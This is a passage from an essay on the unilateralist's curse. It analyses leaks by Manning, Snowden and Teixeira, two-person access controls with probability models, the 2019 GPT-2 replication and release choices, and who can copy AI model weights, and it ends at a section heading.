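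Ellsberg had no such panel to turn to. The senators he approached were worried about their own exposure, and the nearest thing to an independent judgment of the harm came from the *Times*, whose editors had the documents for almost three months before publishing. Max Frankel, who ran the Washington bureau, assured the publisher that these were policy studies and contained no real military secrets. The editors badly wanted the story, so they were hardly neutral, but they had not spent years inside the war effort and could read the documents for themselves. Ellsberg was right not to defer to an imagined majority of cleared officials, many of whom had never opened the study. He would have had good reason to stop if people who had read it, and had nothing to fear from its release, had told him that releasing it would do serious harm.

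## Manning and Snowden: wide access and the two-person rule

The Pentagon Papers existed in a few copies, and Daniel Ellsberg needed many nights to photocopy one. Forty years later, a junior soldier in Iraq could search files from across the American government and copy them onto discs. More people could now release any one secret, and each could release far more secrets.

### Why access grew after 2001

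The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed American agencies for hoarding information that might have exposed the plot. It criticised the "need to know" principle, under which people see a secret only if their work requires it. The commission thought this principle assumed that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefits of sharing. Congress passed several laws to make agencies share more. Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote one of them, said that "need to share" had to replace "need to know".

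The Defense Department already had a suitable network in SIPRNet, a closed internet for classified material that it had created in the mid-1990s. In the Pentagon's testimony to a Senate committee, *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) put the number of users in the department at 400,000 to 500,000. All of them needed a "secret" clearance, which is below "top secret". A search could return material from any connected agency that had opened its files to them, and a large amount of data had little or no further access control.

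The Federation of American Scientists reported an official count of 4.86 million people with clearances for 2011. By October 2013, according to FEDweek, 5.15 million people were eligible to see classified information and 3.09 million had access to some. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) gives 4.2 million and 2.9 million for fiscal year 2019. The number of eligible people fell by 18% in about six years, but the number with access fell by only 6%, so most of the reduction was in people who were eligible but had no access.

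A clearance doesn't let anyone read everything, so none of these totals is N for a particular secret. But for documents on a shared network, N could be in the hundreds of thousands. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, 450,000 users would have an 84% chance of exposing something in a given year. Yet SIPRNet had operated for about 15 years before its first publicly known mass disclosure, which is another sign that the number of users alone predicts leaks poorly. Smaller leaks may have gone unnoticed, however, and the network probably had fewer users at first.

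### Chelsea Manning

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. In early 2010 she gave WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 State Department cables. She also gave it a video of an American helicopter attack that killed two Reuters employees.

At a hearing published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), senators on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked how a private could have copied so much unnoticed. Thomas Ferguson, a Pentagon intelligence official, answered that access depended on a person's job, not rank. He said "we took a risk" so that troops could work quickly. Analysts in the war zone could search any database on the network and carry files on discs to other systems, including those of allied forces, and nobody had to approve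 what Manning copied. About 40% of the department's systems in the continental United States had monitoring software by then, but the patchwork of equipment in the war zone made it hard to install there.

Many of the cables had nothing to do with Iraq. Patrick Kennedy of the State Department explained that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for them and had paid to load them onto a Defense Department database. His department sent its reporting to 65 agencies and thought it would be dangerous to decide who in each agency should read a given cable. It left that decision to the agencies. The military in Iraq had chosen speed over tight controls, so neither department limited Manning's access to what her work required.

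Manning explained her reasons to her court martial in February 2013. She hoped the war reports would start a public debate about the role of the military and American foreign policy. The helicopter video had disturbed her. She thought the cables might embarrass the United States but would not damage it. She said she contacted the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* first and turned to WikiLeaks after neither showed interest.

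Manning could not have checked this judgment cable by cable. At one a minute for eight hours a day, reading 250,000 cables would take more than 500 days. The basic model gives each secret its own disclosure value, but Manning released many at once, based on an estimate of their combined value. A collection can be worth releasing on balance and still contain items that do serious harm. Ellsberg, by contrast, had read the study he leaked and held back four volumes. Manning left the selection to WikiLeaks. It published all the cables unredacted in September 2011, after a book by two *Guardian* journalists had revealed the password to a copy already circulating online.

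Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the disclosures had endangered people who cooperated with the United States. But at Manning's sentencing, the general who had led the Pentagon's damage review could not name anyone the enemy had killed because of the disclosures. In *The Death of Secrecy*, a 2011 commentary in the CIA's journal, Miller argues that Manning was not a whistleblower, because the term applies only to people who reveal misconduct or negligence. His objection fits many of the cables, which recorded ordinary diplomacy, but it is much weaker for the helicopter video. The court sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

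### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked for an NSA contractor as a system administrator in Hawaii. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told the House of Representatives that an administrator runs part of a network and sets up its auditing. The people best placed to copy files therefore also managed some of the records that would show the copying. The Washington Times (2013) reported Alexander's estimate that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access to parts of the network. The NSA had outsourced much of its computing about 14 years earlier, according to *NSA Director*, a report by the military news service DVIDS.

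The NSA did tightly restrict access to some of its data. The House Intelligence Committee's *Disclosure of National Security Agency Surveillance Programs* (2013) records testimony that only 20 analysts and two managers could approve a search of the NSA's database of American phone records. But this limit did not stop an administrator from taking documents that described the programme, so far more than 22 people could reveal that it existed.

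The Department of Defense Inspector General later said that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Snowden has said he took far fewer than officials claimed. The documents included the description of PRISM, the programme Grimes used to derive one of his leak rates.

*Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) says that Snowden wanted to prove that senior officials had lied to Congress about surveillance, after other employees' internal complaints had failed. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Clapper's testimony can't be the whole explanation, because by the inspector general's dates Snowden had started copying seven months earlier, but it may have made him more determined.

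Snowden told the *Washington Post* at the end of 2013 that he had wanted to give society a chance to decide whether to change, not to change it himself. He gave the files to journalists and asked them to judge what to publish. This is close to counting outsiders in an imagined vote, but citizens could vote on surveillance only after somebody had told them about it. Snowden left decisions about policy and publication to others, but he alone decided to end the secrecy.

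A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the phone-records programme had gone beyond what the law allowed, and Congress ended bulk collection that year. Disclosing this programme probably did more good than harm. The value of disclosing the many documents about spying on foreign targets is much harder to judge, because most evidence of any harm is still classified.

### Two people at the keyboard

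Two-person control means nobody can access or copy protected material unless a second authorised person approves or takes part. The Pentagon adopted it in a limited form after Manning's disclosures. By March 2011 it had disabled copying to discs and other removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. The rest could still copy files under strict controls, such as designated terminals that required two people.

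Alexander extended the idea to the NSA's administrators. He told Congress on 18 June 2013 that the agency was working on a two-person rule, and Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported a month later that the agency was introducing it. According to details quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the agency locked its server rooms so that only a team of two could enter, and about 15,000 sites needed changes.

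In August Alexander announced that he would also cut the number of administrators by about 90%. IT Pro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* describes this as a reduction from 1,000 to 100, with machines taking over the work. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that anyone could automate so much of the job. He expected the agency to still need thousands of administrators, some of whom would become whistleblowers. But in *Protecting Against Leakers* he calls limiting the number of trusted people the best defence, so his doubts were about whether the NSA could make such a cut.

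The inspector general's August 2016 audit supports those doubts. The NSA had started 40 security measures after Snowden's leak and told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The auditors examined seven they considered especially important. They found that the agency had carried out two effectively and two partially, and had not effectively carried out the other three.

Two-person access was one of the partial successes. The auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited. The measure they checked covered data centres and machine rooms, so even if implemented perfectly, it would not by itself have stopped an administrator from copying files over the network.

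The attempt to reduce access went worse. Before 2013 the agency did not know how many people had privileged access, meaning more than ordinary users need. It had counted them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce. After the leak it removed this access from some users arbitrarily and made them apply to get it back. The number of users with privileged access then rose steadily. The same thing happened with staff allowed to move data on removable media. The agency counted their applications, found fewer than its unsupported estimate of the earlier total, and reported a reduction.

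FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had reduced its number of administrators. The audit confirms that the agency removed access from some people who did not need it, but the later increase is hard to reconcile with a lasting 90% cut. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leak, had reduced the risk considerably and could never eliminate it. That is a fair reply, but the NSA didn't know its starting number, so it can't tell whether it has reduced N.

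Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's inspector general had again criticised the agency for not properly implementing two-person controls in data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding, as did Burgess's *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022), nearly nine years after Alexander announced the rule.

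### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks at a base on Cape Cod. His job gave him a top-secret clearance and access to a network that carried more sensitive intelligence than SIPRNet. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players. The documents spread widely in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him that month. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

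He didn't claim to be exposing wrongdoing. Friends in the group said he wanted to keep them informed, and prosecutors said he wanted to impress them. None of the friends had passed a background check, and the public learned of the documents because one of them reposted some elsewhere.

Teixeira does not fit the definition of a dissenting insider because he was not trying to serve the common good. The principle of conformity would not have affected him, since he never asked whether release would help the public. Limiting access works whatever the leaker's motive, and his case shows that access was still broad after the Manning and Snowden scandals. The Air Force inspector general found that night-shift staff could print large amounts of classified material without supervision.

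Supervisors had warned Teixeira more than once about looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. The inspector general concluded that several colleagues knew enough to report him, and that the leaks might have ended months earlier if any of them had done so properly. Having more colleagues around did little to protect the secrets. This could be diffusion of responsibility again, although the inspector general also found that some supervisors deliberately kept the matter quiet.

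### How much a second person helps

Suppose 100 insiders have access to a secret, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to disclose it. The chance that none is willing is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so if one person can disclose it alone, the chance that it gets out is 63.4%.

If release takes two people, the cases with exactly one willing insider no longer matter. Their probability is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99, or 37.0%. In general, the chance that at least two of N insiders are willing is

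1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1),

which is 26.4% here. Exactly two are willing 18.5% of the time, so a rule that required three people would lower the chance to 7.9%.

These figures assume that willing insiders can find each other, as they sometimes do. Schneier compares the NSA's rule with measures taken after John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, sold American code material to the Soviet Union. Walker had recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The Daily Dot pointed out that two insiders working together would defeat the NSA's rule.

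The two-person rule is much harder to get around when insiders can't choose their partners. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of being willing, and each willing insider makes one attempt with a randomly assigned partner. The chance that a particular insider and that partner are both willing is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With 100 insiders, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 1%.

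| Insiders, each willing with probability 1% | One person is enough | Two needed, and they can find each other | Two needed, random partner, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 9% |

With 100 insiders, a two-person rule is about as good as cutting the group to 30 if conspirators can find each other, and as good as cutting it to one if pairs are assigned at random. In a group of 1,000, the rule is almost worthless if conspirators can find each other, because on average ten people are willing to leak. An agency of that size needs random pairing, a much smaller group, or both.

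An insider could keep asking different colleagues, but anyone who refuses might report the approach. If 1% of colleagues would agree and 10% of those who refuse would report it, each request has a 1% chance of gaining an accomplice and a 9.9% chance of leading to a report. The insider would find an accomplice before being reported only about 9% of the time.

Careless partners are a bigger problem than willing ones. If partners approve a fifth of requests without looking, the secret leaks about 19% of the time under random pairing, instead of 1%. The NSA told Congress in a 2014 memo that a colleague had typed his password at Snowden's computer, at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, the colleague helped Snowden without agreeing to the leak, and a two-person rule could fail in the same way.

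Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) objected that the two-person rule would make it harder to blow the whistle. In the model, whether it does depends on how many colleagues would agree to the release. With ten well-meaning insiders who each judge correctly 84.1% of the time whether release would be harmful or beneficial, random pairing cuts the chance of a harmful release (V* = −1) from 82% to 19%. A secret whose release would be beneficial (V* = +1) still almost always comes out, because most partners are willing. Giving only one insider access instead would reduce the chance of a harmful release to 15.9%, but it would also block 15.9% of beneficial releases.

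By this calculation, two-person control is the better remedy, because it works like a small vote. But the calculation assumes that insiders dare to ask a colleague. A colleague may agree that a secret should come out and still be unwilling to commit a crime, and an insider can't know who would refuse or report the request. Techdirt's objection is therefore stronger in practice than in the model, particularly where the penalties are severe.

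### What the limits cost

Schneier notes that two-person control can double personnel costs, while vetting one person for a top-secret clearance costs about $4,000. It also slows people down, which is why the military gave analysts in Iraq such free access. Cutting the number of administrators saves salaries only if machines can do their work.

Restricting what each person can read creates the same problem it did at Los Alamos, because nobody knows in advance who will need which fact. Collins proposed giving people only the information that matched their jobs and requiring a supervisor's approval for anything else. Takai and Ferguson replied that this could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts of data. Manning was an intelligence analyst, so the proposal might have kept her from reading cables about distant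 countries but probably not the war reports.

After the cables came out, the State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to its cable database but kept its other channels open. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Senate hearing, feared that agencies would use the leak as an excuse to hoard information again. He and Collins cited the 2009 shootings at Fort Hood, in which thirteen people died. Before the attack, counterterrorism investigators had failed to tell the Army about the gunman's messages to a terrorist suspect. No one can say whether better sharing would have saved the victims, but the example shows that restricting information can also endanger lives.

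Miller thought the government had gone much too far towards sharing, but he also described the damage that pulling back would do. Two senior diplomats had told him they would no longer put anything sensitive in their reports. He expected candid accounts to move to secure phone calls and emails addressed to one person, which most analysts would never see and no later researcher could search. Officials can therefore reduce N without a formal rule by writing less down, and analysts then lose the information even if they keep their clearances.

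Limiting access also means that fewer people might notice abuse and that anyone who reports it is easier to identify. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues call the people who could plausibly have been the source of a leak the "anonymity set". Snowden could have hidden among tens of thousands of technical staff, although he chose to identify himself. In most workplaces, only a handful of people know about any particular wrongdoing, and sometimes only one does.

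The two effects reinforce each other. If ten insiders each expect to lose one unit of V* by disclosing, a beneficial secret (V* = +1) comes out 99.9% of the time and a harmful one (V* = −1) 21% of the time. Cutting the group to two lowers the chance of a beneficial release to 75%. If being one of only two suspects also doubles the expected loss, the chance of release falls to 29% for a beneficial secret and 0.3% for a harmful one. That trade may be worthwhile for a weapon design, but it would be a poor one for a surveillance programme that might be illegal.

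Tighter controls may also make people more willing to leak. There is little direct evidence of this, but employees who feel distrusted may become less loyal. If an agency cuts the number of people with access from 100 to 50, but each person's chance of leaking rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one leak stays about the same, at 64%.

Random pairing is less vulnerable to resentment. If all 100 insiders become twice as willing to leak, the chance of a leak rises from 1% to about 4%. Each would have to become about ten times as willing for the chance to approach 60%. Anger that widespread is more likely when staff discover something indefensible than when they dislike the security rules.

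## GPT-2 in 2019: one developer withheld his copy, two others released theirs

Two-person control and shorter access lists only restrain people inside an organisation. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its AI model GPT-2, and outsiders built their own copies from the published description. Connor Leahy announced that he would release his copy and invited people to talk him out of it, then decided not to release it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released theirs. N, the number of people who can release a secret alone, therefore includes everyone who can recreate it, and nobody has a list of those people.

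### OpenAI's decision

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can also write new text. OpenAI trained four versions, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but released only the smallest version.

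Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next two versions in May and August. It hoped the delay would give researchers time to study each version and the public time to become more suspicious of what they read.

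OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and said it was "not sure" the decision was right, as quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). It knew that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. The Gradient's *OpenAI* argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety.

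Four outside research groups studied the withheld versions for OpenAI. Some signed a legal agreement and received the model itself, while others could use a secure interface to generate text. A group with only the interface could test the model, so OpenAI could get a second opinion without increasing the number of parties able to release it.

### Leahy's copy

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that the copy took him about 200 hours and cost 600 to 800 euros. The cost was this low because a Google programme for researchers lent him the computers. He promised to publish the model on 1 July 2019 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

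On 6 June, according to a list of his posts, Leahy published a long essay defending the plan. He thought releasing the model could help people learn to cope with misinformation. Three OpenAI employees, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, then talked with him for an hour. He learned that they had debated the decision more than their announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced.

Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed Leahy's mind with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. He argued that someone will eventually build a model that really is dangerous, and that by then researchers will need an established habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would withhold his copy. He still stood by most of his original essay, and he reported that many of the people who had written to him, perhaps most, wanted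 him to release the model.

So Leahy changed his decision much more than his opinion. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, although he deferred to a norm he wanted researchers to adopt rather than to a majority.

Leahy also had an advantage over Theodore Hall and Daniel Ellsberg because he could tell the public that his copy existed without releasing it, and so could ask strangers for advice. Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had not announced his plan publicly.

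The consultation also exposed a factual mistake. OpenAI helped Leahy test his model properly, and he published the results in *Addendum* as perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy concluded that his copy probably wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. His earlier tests had overrated it because he had let training material mix with the test material. He and his critics had therefore spent a week arguing about a much more powerful model than the one he had. Insiders' errors about V* are usually about what a release would lead to, but Leahy was also wrong about how capable his model was.

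He still withheld his copy because he thought that its faults were easy to fix and that somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one. Releasing it would also have undermined his argument about norms.

### Allowing for other people's silence

Someone who can't consult anybody can still treat other people's silence as evidence. Bostrom and colleagues adapt this idea from auctions, where careful bidders bid less to allow for the winner's curse.

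A dissenter's choice makes a difference only if nobody else releases the secret. The dissenter should therefore ask what V* is likely to be if everyone else has judged against release. Let T be the personal estimate at which release and silence look equally good in that situation:

E[V* | my estimate = T, all others below T] = 0.

Here E is the average value of V* in cases that meet the conditions after the bar. If everyone follows the rule, each person releases the secret only when their own estimate is above T.

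To find T, we need to know what secrets are worth before anyone examines them. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the secrets' values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each person's errors follow the same curve. A person acting alone should then use T = 0, as in the basic model.

Call the two people's estimates x and y. These and the starting expectation of zero are equally reliable guides to V*, so the best estimate is their average, (x + y + 0)/3. If x = T, this average is zero only if y is −T on average. We therefore need the T for which a silent colleague's estimate averages −T.

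Someone who knows only their own estimate, T, expects V* to be T/2, with a variance of 1/2. The colleague's estimate, y, includes its own error with a variance of 1, so y has a mean of T/2 and a variance of 3/2, or a standard deviation of 1.225.

The colleague stays silent if y is below T. The average of the part of a bell curve below a cut-off is the mean minus the standard deviation times φ(a)/F(a). Here a is the distance from the mean up to the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and F(a) is the share of the curve below a. In this case a = (T − T/2)/1.225 = 0.408T. Setting the average equal to −T gives

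T/2 − 1.225 φ(0.408T)/F(0.408T) = −T,

which rearranges to

T = 0.816 φ(0.408T)/F(0.408T).

This equation can't be solved exactly, but trial and error finds T quickly. Putting T = 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.65. Putting each result back in gives 0.52, 0.545 and then 0.540, so T is about 0.54. At that point, the dissenter's own estimate suggests that release is worth 0.27, and the colleague's silence is just enough evidence to cancel it.

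The same reasoning gives a threshold of about 1 for four people and 1.13 for five. The table compares people who act on their own estimates with people who use the raised threshold.

| People | T | Harmful release (V* = −1), own estimate | Harmful release, raised threshold | Beneficial release (V* = +1), own estimate | Beneficial release, raised threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
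| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 97.5% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 99.99% | 94.9% |

With the raised threshold, adding people makes both kinds of mistake rarer in these examples. Five people who never speak to each other release the harmful secret about half as often as one person would. They still do worse than five people deciding by majority vote, who make each kind of mistake only 3.1% of the time.

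### If everyone makes the same allowance

A rule like this is useful only if people have no reason to break it. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers people who want the same outcome, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. He proves that the best strategy they could all share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can improve the expected result by being the only one to change strategy.

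The proof depends on the people being identical. If everyone makes the same tiny change, the effect on the expected result is the sum of N equal individual effects. When the shared strategy is already the best, that sum can't be positive, so no individual effect can be positive either. Armstrong adds that a group might do better by giving its members different roles, but identical people who can't communicate have no way to assign them.

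The basic model of the curse assumes that people act on their own impressions without considering when their choice matters. In *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, Sami Petersen argues more generally that rational altruists would consider this, even if they knew nothing about each other's opinions. The paper applies a 1998 analysis of jury voting by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer.

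In Petersen's version, release is either good or bad, with equal probability, and each person has an impression of which it is. If everyone with a favourable impression releases the secret, one person's choice matters only when all the others have unfavourable impressions. In a group of three or more, those outnumber the person's own favourable impression, so a rational person stays silent.

But everyone else can work this out too. If they all stay silent whatever they think, their silence is no longer evidence of anything, and each person should go back to relying on their own impression. Petersen resolves this circle by having people randomise. Those with an unfavourable impression stay silent, and those with a favourable one release the secret with some probability s. If each impression is right with probability q, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, s has to satisfy

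q(1 − qs)^(N−1) = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)s)^(N−1).

The left side is the chance, given a favourable impression, that release is good and nobody else releases. The right side is the chance, given the same impression, that release is bad and nobody else releases. When the two are equal, someone with a favourable impression has no reason to prefer either choice. For 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, s, the chance that someone with a favourable impression releases, is 14.5%.

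| Rule for 15 people, each right 75% of the time | Harmful secret released | Beneficial secret withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Release on any favourable impression | 98.7% | nearly 0% |
| Randomise, with s = 14.5% | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that someone releases a harmful secret approaches 100% if each person acts on their own impression. If they randomise, the chance levels off at about 42% when each person is right 75% of the time, and at 24% when each is right 90% of the time. Petersen is therefore right that the basic model exaggerates the danger among rational people.

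Even so, 42.6% is a poor result. Averaged over the two kinds of mistake, the 15 rational people are wrong 30% of the time, while any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time. They do worse than the groups that use a raised threshold because their impressions can only be favourable or unfavourable. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an estimate can be far above zero, so a high threshold lets only the strongest estimates count. Petersen concludes that rational people should still collaborate if they can, because a majority vote works far better.

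Armstrong's proof also shows a weakness in any strategy that relies on randomising. If the other 14 people keep to 14.5%, the fifteenth has no reason either to do the same or to deviate, because releasing on every favourable impression would not make the expected result any worse. But if all 15 reason this way and act on it, they are back in the first row of the table.

### What the calculation requires

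A dissenter has to know N, the number of people who could release the secret, to set the threshold. If five people each believe that only one other person could release it, they use a threshold of 0.54 instead of 1.13. The chance that at least one of them releases it when V* = −1 is then 27% instead of 8%.

N was particularly hard to know for GPT-2. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It said these conversations were difficult because companies had to talk candidly about private systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. A student in Munich had little chance of identifying the other groups, since even OpenAI found it hard.

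The dissenter also has to know how widely people's errors spread and how much releases of this kind are usually worth. With two people, doubling the spread of errors raises the threshold from 0.54 to 1.04. If similar releases have been worth +0.5 on average, instead of zero, the threshold falls to 0.21. In 2019 nobody had a record of earlier language-model releases to base these numbers on. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the full calculation will usually be impractical, because people have limited ability to calculate and can seldom express an action's value as a single number.

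The strength of a colleague's silence as evidence depends on how that colleague decides. If the colleague would release the secret on any estimate above zero, silence means that the colleague thinks release would be harmful, and the dissenter should raise the threshold to 0.84. If the colleague would never release anything, silence is not evidence and the threshold returns to zero.

Leahy's decision is an example of this problem. He withheld his copy to support a norm, while still believing most of his case for release. An outsider who knew only that he had withheld it might have taken this as evidence that the model was dangerous, when it was mainly evidence that he wanted researchers to cooperate. If many people defer for such reasons, their restraint becomes a poor guide to whether a release is dangerous.

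Some evidence suggests that people reason as the calculation requires. Petersen cites an experiment in which individual jurors' votes followed the logic of unanimity rules, although the theory predicted group verdicts less well, and a study of federal auctions in which companies allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But in Holt and Sherman's experiment, most buyers seemed not to make this kind of allowance. Most people who consider releasing a secret do so only once, so they can't learn from past losses as companies that bid regularly can.

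### Gokaslan and Cohen's release

Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. They published their copy in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. The same Google programme that had helped Leahy provided their computing. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, values that computing at about $50,000 and reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Their copy therefore seems to have been much closer to the original than Leahy's.

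They gave several reasons for publishing. OpenAI's strategy assumed that copying GPT-2 was difficult and took specialist knowledge, but two beginners had managed it, so many others could too. They also thought large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, and they wanted other researchers to be able to build on their work. They had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details.

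Their point about detection had some support. Solaiman and colleagues discuss the argument by the developers of Grover, a similar model, that releasing large models helps people defend against them. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is perfect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

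Their argument that others could do the same is weaker than it looks. Publishing first would change little if another group was going to publish anyway. If no other group was going to, then several capable groups had considered the same choice and held back, which is a reason to reconsider. Petersen's argument starts here, because a person's choice matters only in this second case.

Even so, Gokaslan and Cohen had good reason not to give others' restraint much weight. Some groups, including Grover's developers, had explicitly followed OpenAI's example, so their caution was not fully independent of OpenAI's judgment. Leahy held back mostly out of concern for norms. The stakes had also fallen by August, because a version half the size of the withheld one was already public.

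Once the two other developers had released their copy, Leahy's decision to withhold his no longer protected anything. Szilard's pact in 1939 likewise required every group to hold back, and one refusal was enough to end it.

OpenAI could not have prevented this by restricting its own staff. Google was better placed to prevent it, since it supplied the computers for both copies. Leahy remembered that Google had not asked him for any formal qualifications. Google's staff could have asked what he and the Brown students planned to publish, although that would have let one company decide which research to allow.

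### The misuse that OpenAI feared

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). By then, according to OpenAI, others had released larger language models. OpenAI also had results from a survey by Cornell University researchers, in which people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

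OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no clear cases of misuse. Most of the people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. The talk had declined by May, and Solaiman and colleagues think much of it began with press coverage of OpenAI's own warning.

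This evidence has two large gaps. Skilled criminals and government agencies don't usually plan in public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI also gathered the evidence before it released the full model, when only smaller versions and, from August, the Brown copy were available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible. They trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that these versions could produce propaganda for four ideologies.

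Meanwhile, people had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as correcting grammar and completing code. The disclosure value of the full model was therefore probably small by November, and may well have been positive. If so, Gokaslan and Cohen's release did little harm, and Leahy's restraint would have prevented little harm even if everyone had followed it.

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalls that OpenAI made "some very confident claims" about safety and policy at the time of GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as believing that well-founded forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that he and others have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. If Clark is right, a group can agree that a release is dangerous and still be years too early, and someone who treats the group's silence as evidence will then make the same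 mistake.

Waiting for the danger to become clear also makes a release harder to prevent, because recreating a model keeps getting cheaper. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated in January 2026 that the original training run cost about $43,000 and that he could now train a slightly better model for about $73. In 2019, copying GPT-2 took a well-funded laboratory or free computers from Google. Now anyone with some programming skill can afford to do it, so far more people would have to hold back to keep such a model unreleased.

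## Model weights at AI laboratories: who can copy them

Rebuilding GPT-2 has become cheap, but very few organisations could rebuild a leading model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copying a finished model is far cheaper because its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are just files. The people who could release such a model are therefore mainly those who can reach the files: some of the laboratory's employees, some staff at partner companies, and anybody who breaks in.

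Model weights fit the unilateralist's curse better than most secrets do. One copy is enough for a release, and whoever receives it can run the model without having to trust the person who released it. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Nobody can undo a release. Once the weights are public, guarding the original copies is pointless, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or enforce safeguards on it.

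People also disagree about whether releasing the weights would do good. *Policy Approaches*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, sets out the argument that restricting weights makes it harder for malicious people to adapt models for harm. Supporters of openness argue, much as Gokaslan and Cohen did in 2019, that researchers need the models to study them and build defences. An employee who agrees with these supporters and can copy the weights is a potential dissenting insider.

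Access limits have a better chance of protecting model weights than they had of protecting the secrets of the atomic bomb. Theodore Hall carried what he knew out of Los Alamos in his head, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, the design that the weights fill in, and RAND considers that much harder to protect.

### Two leaks from outside the developer

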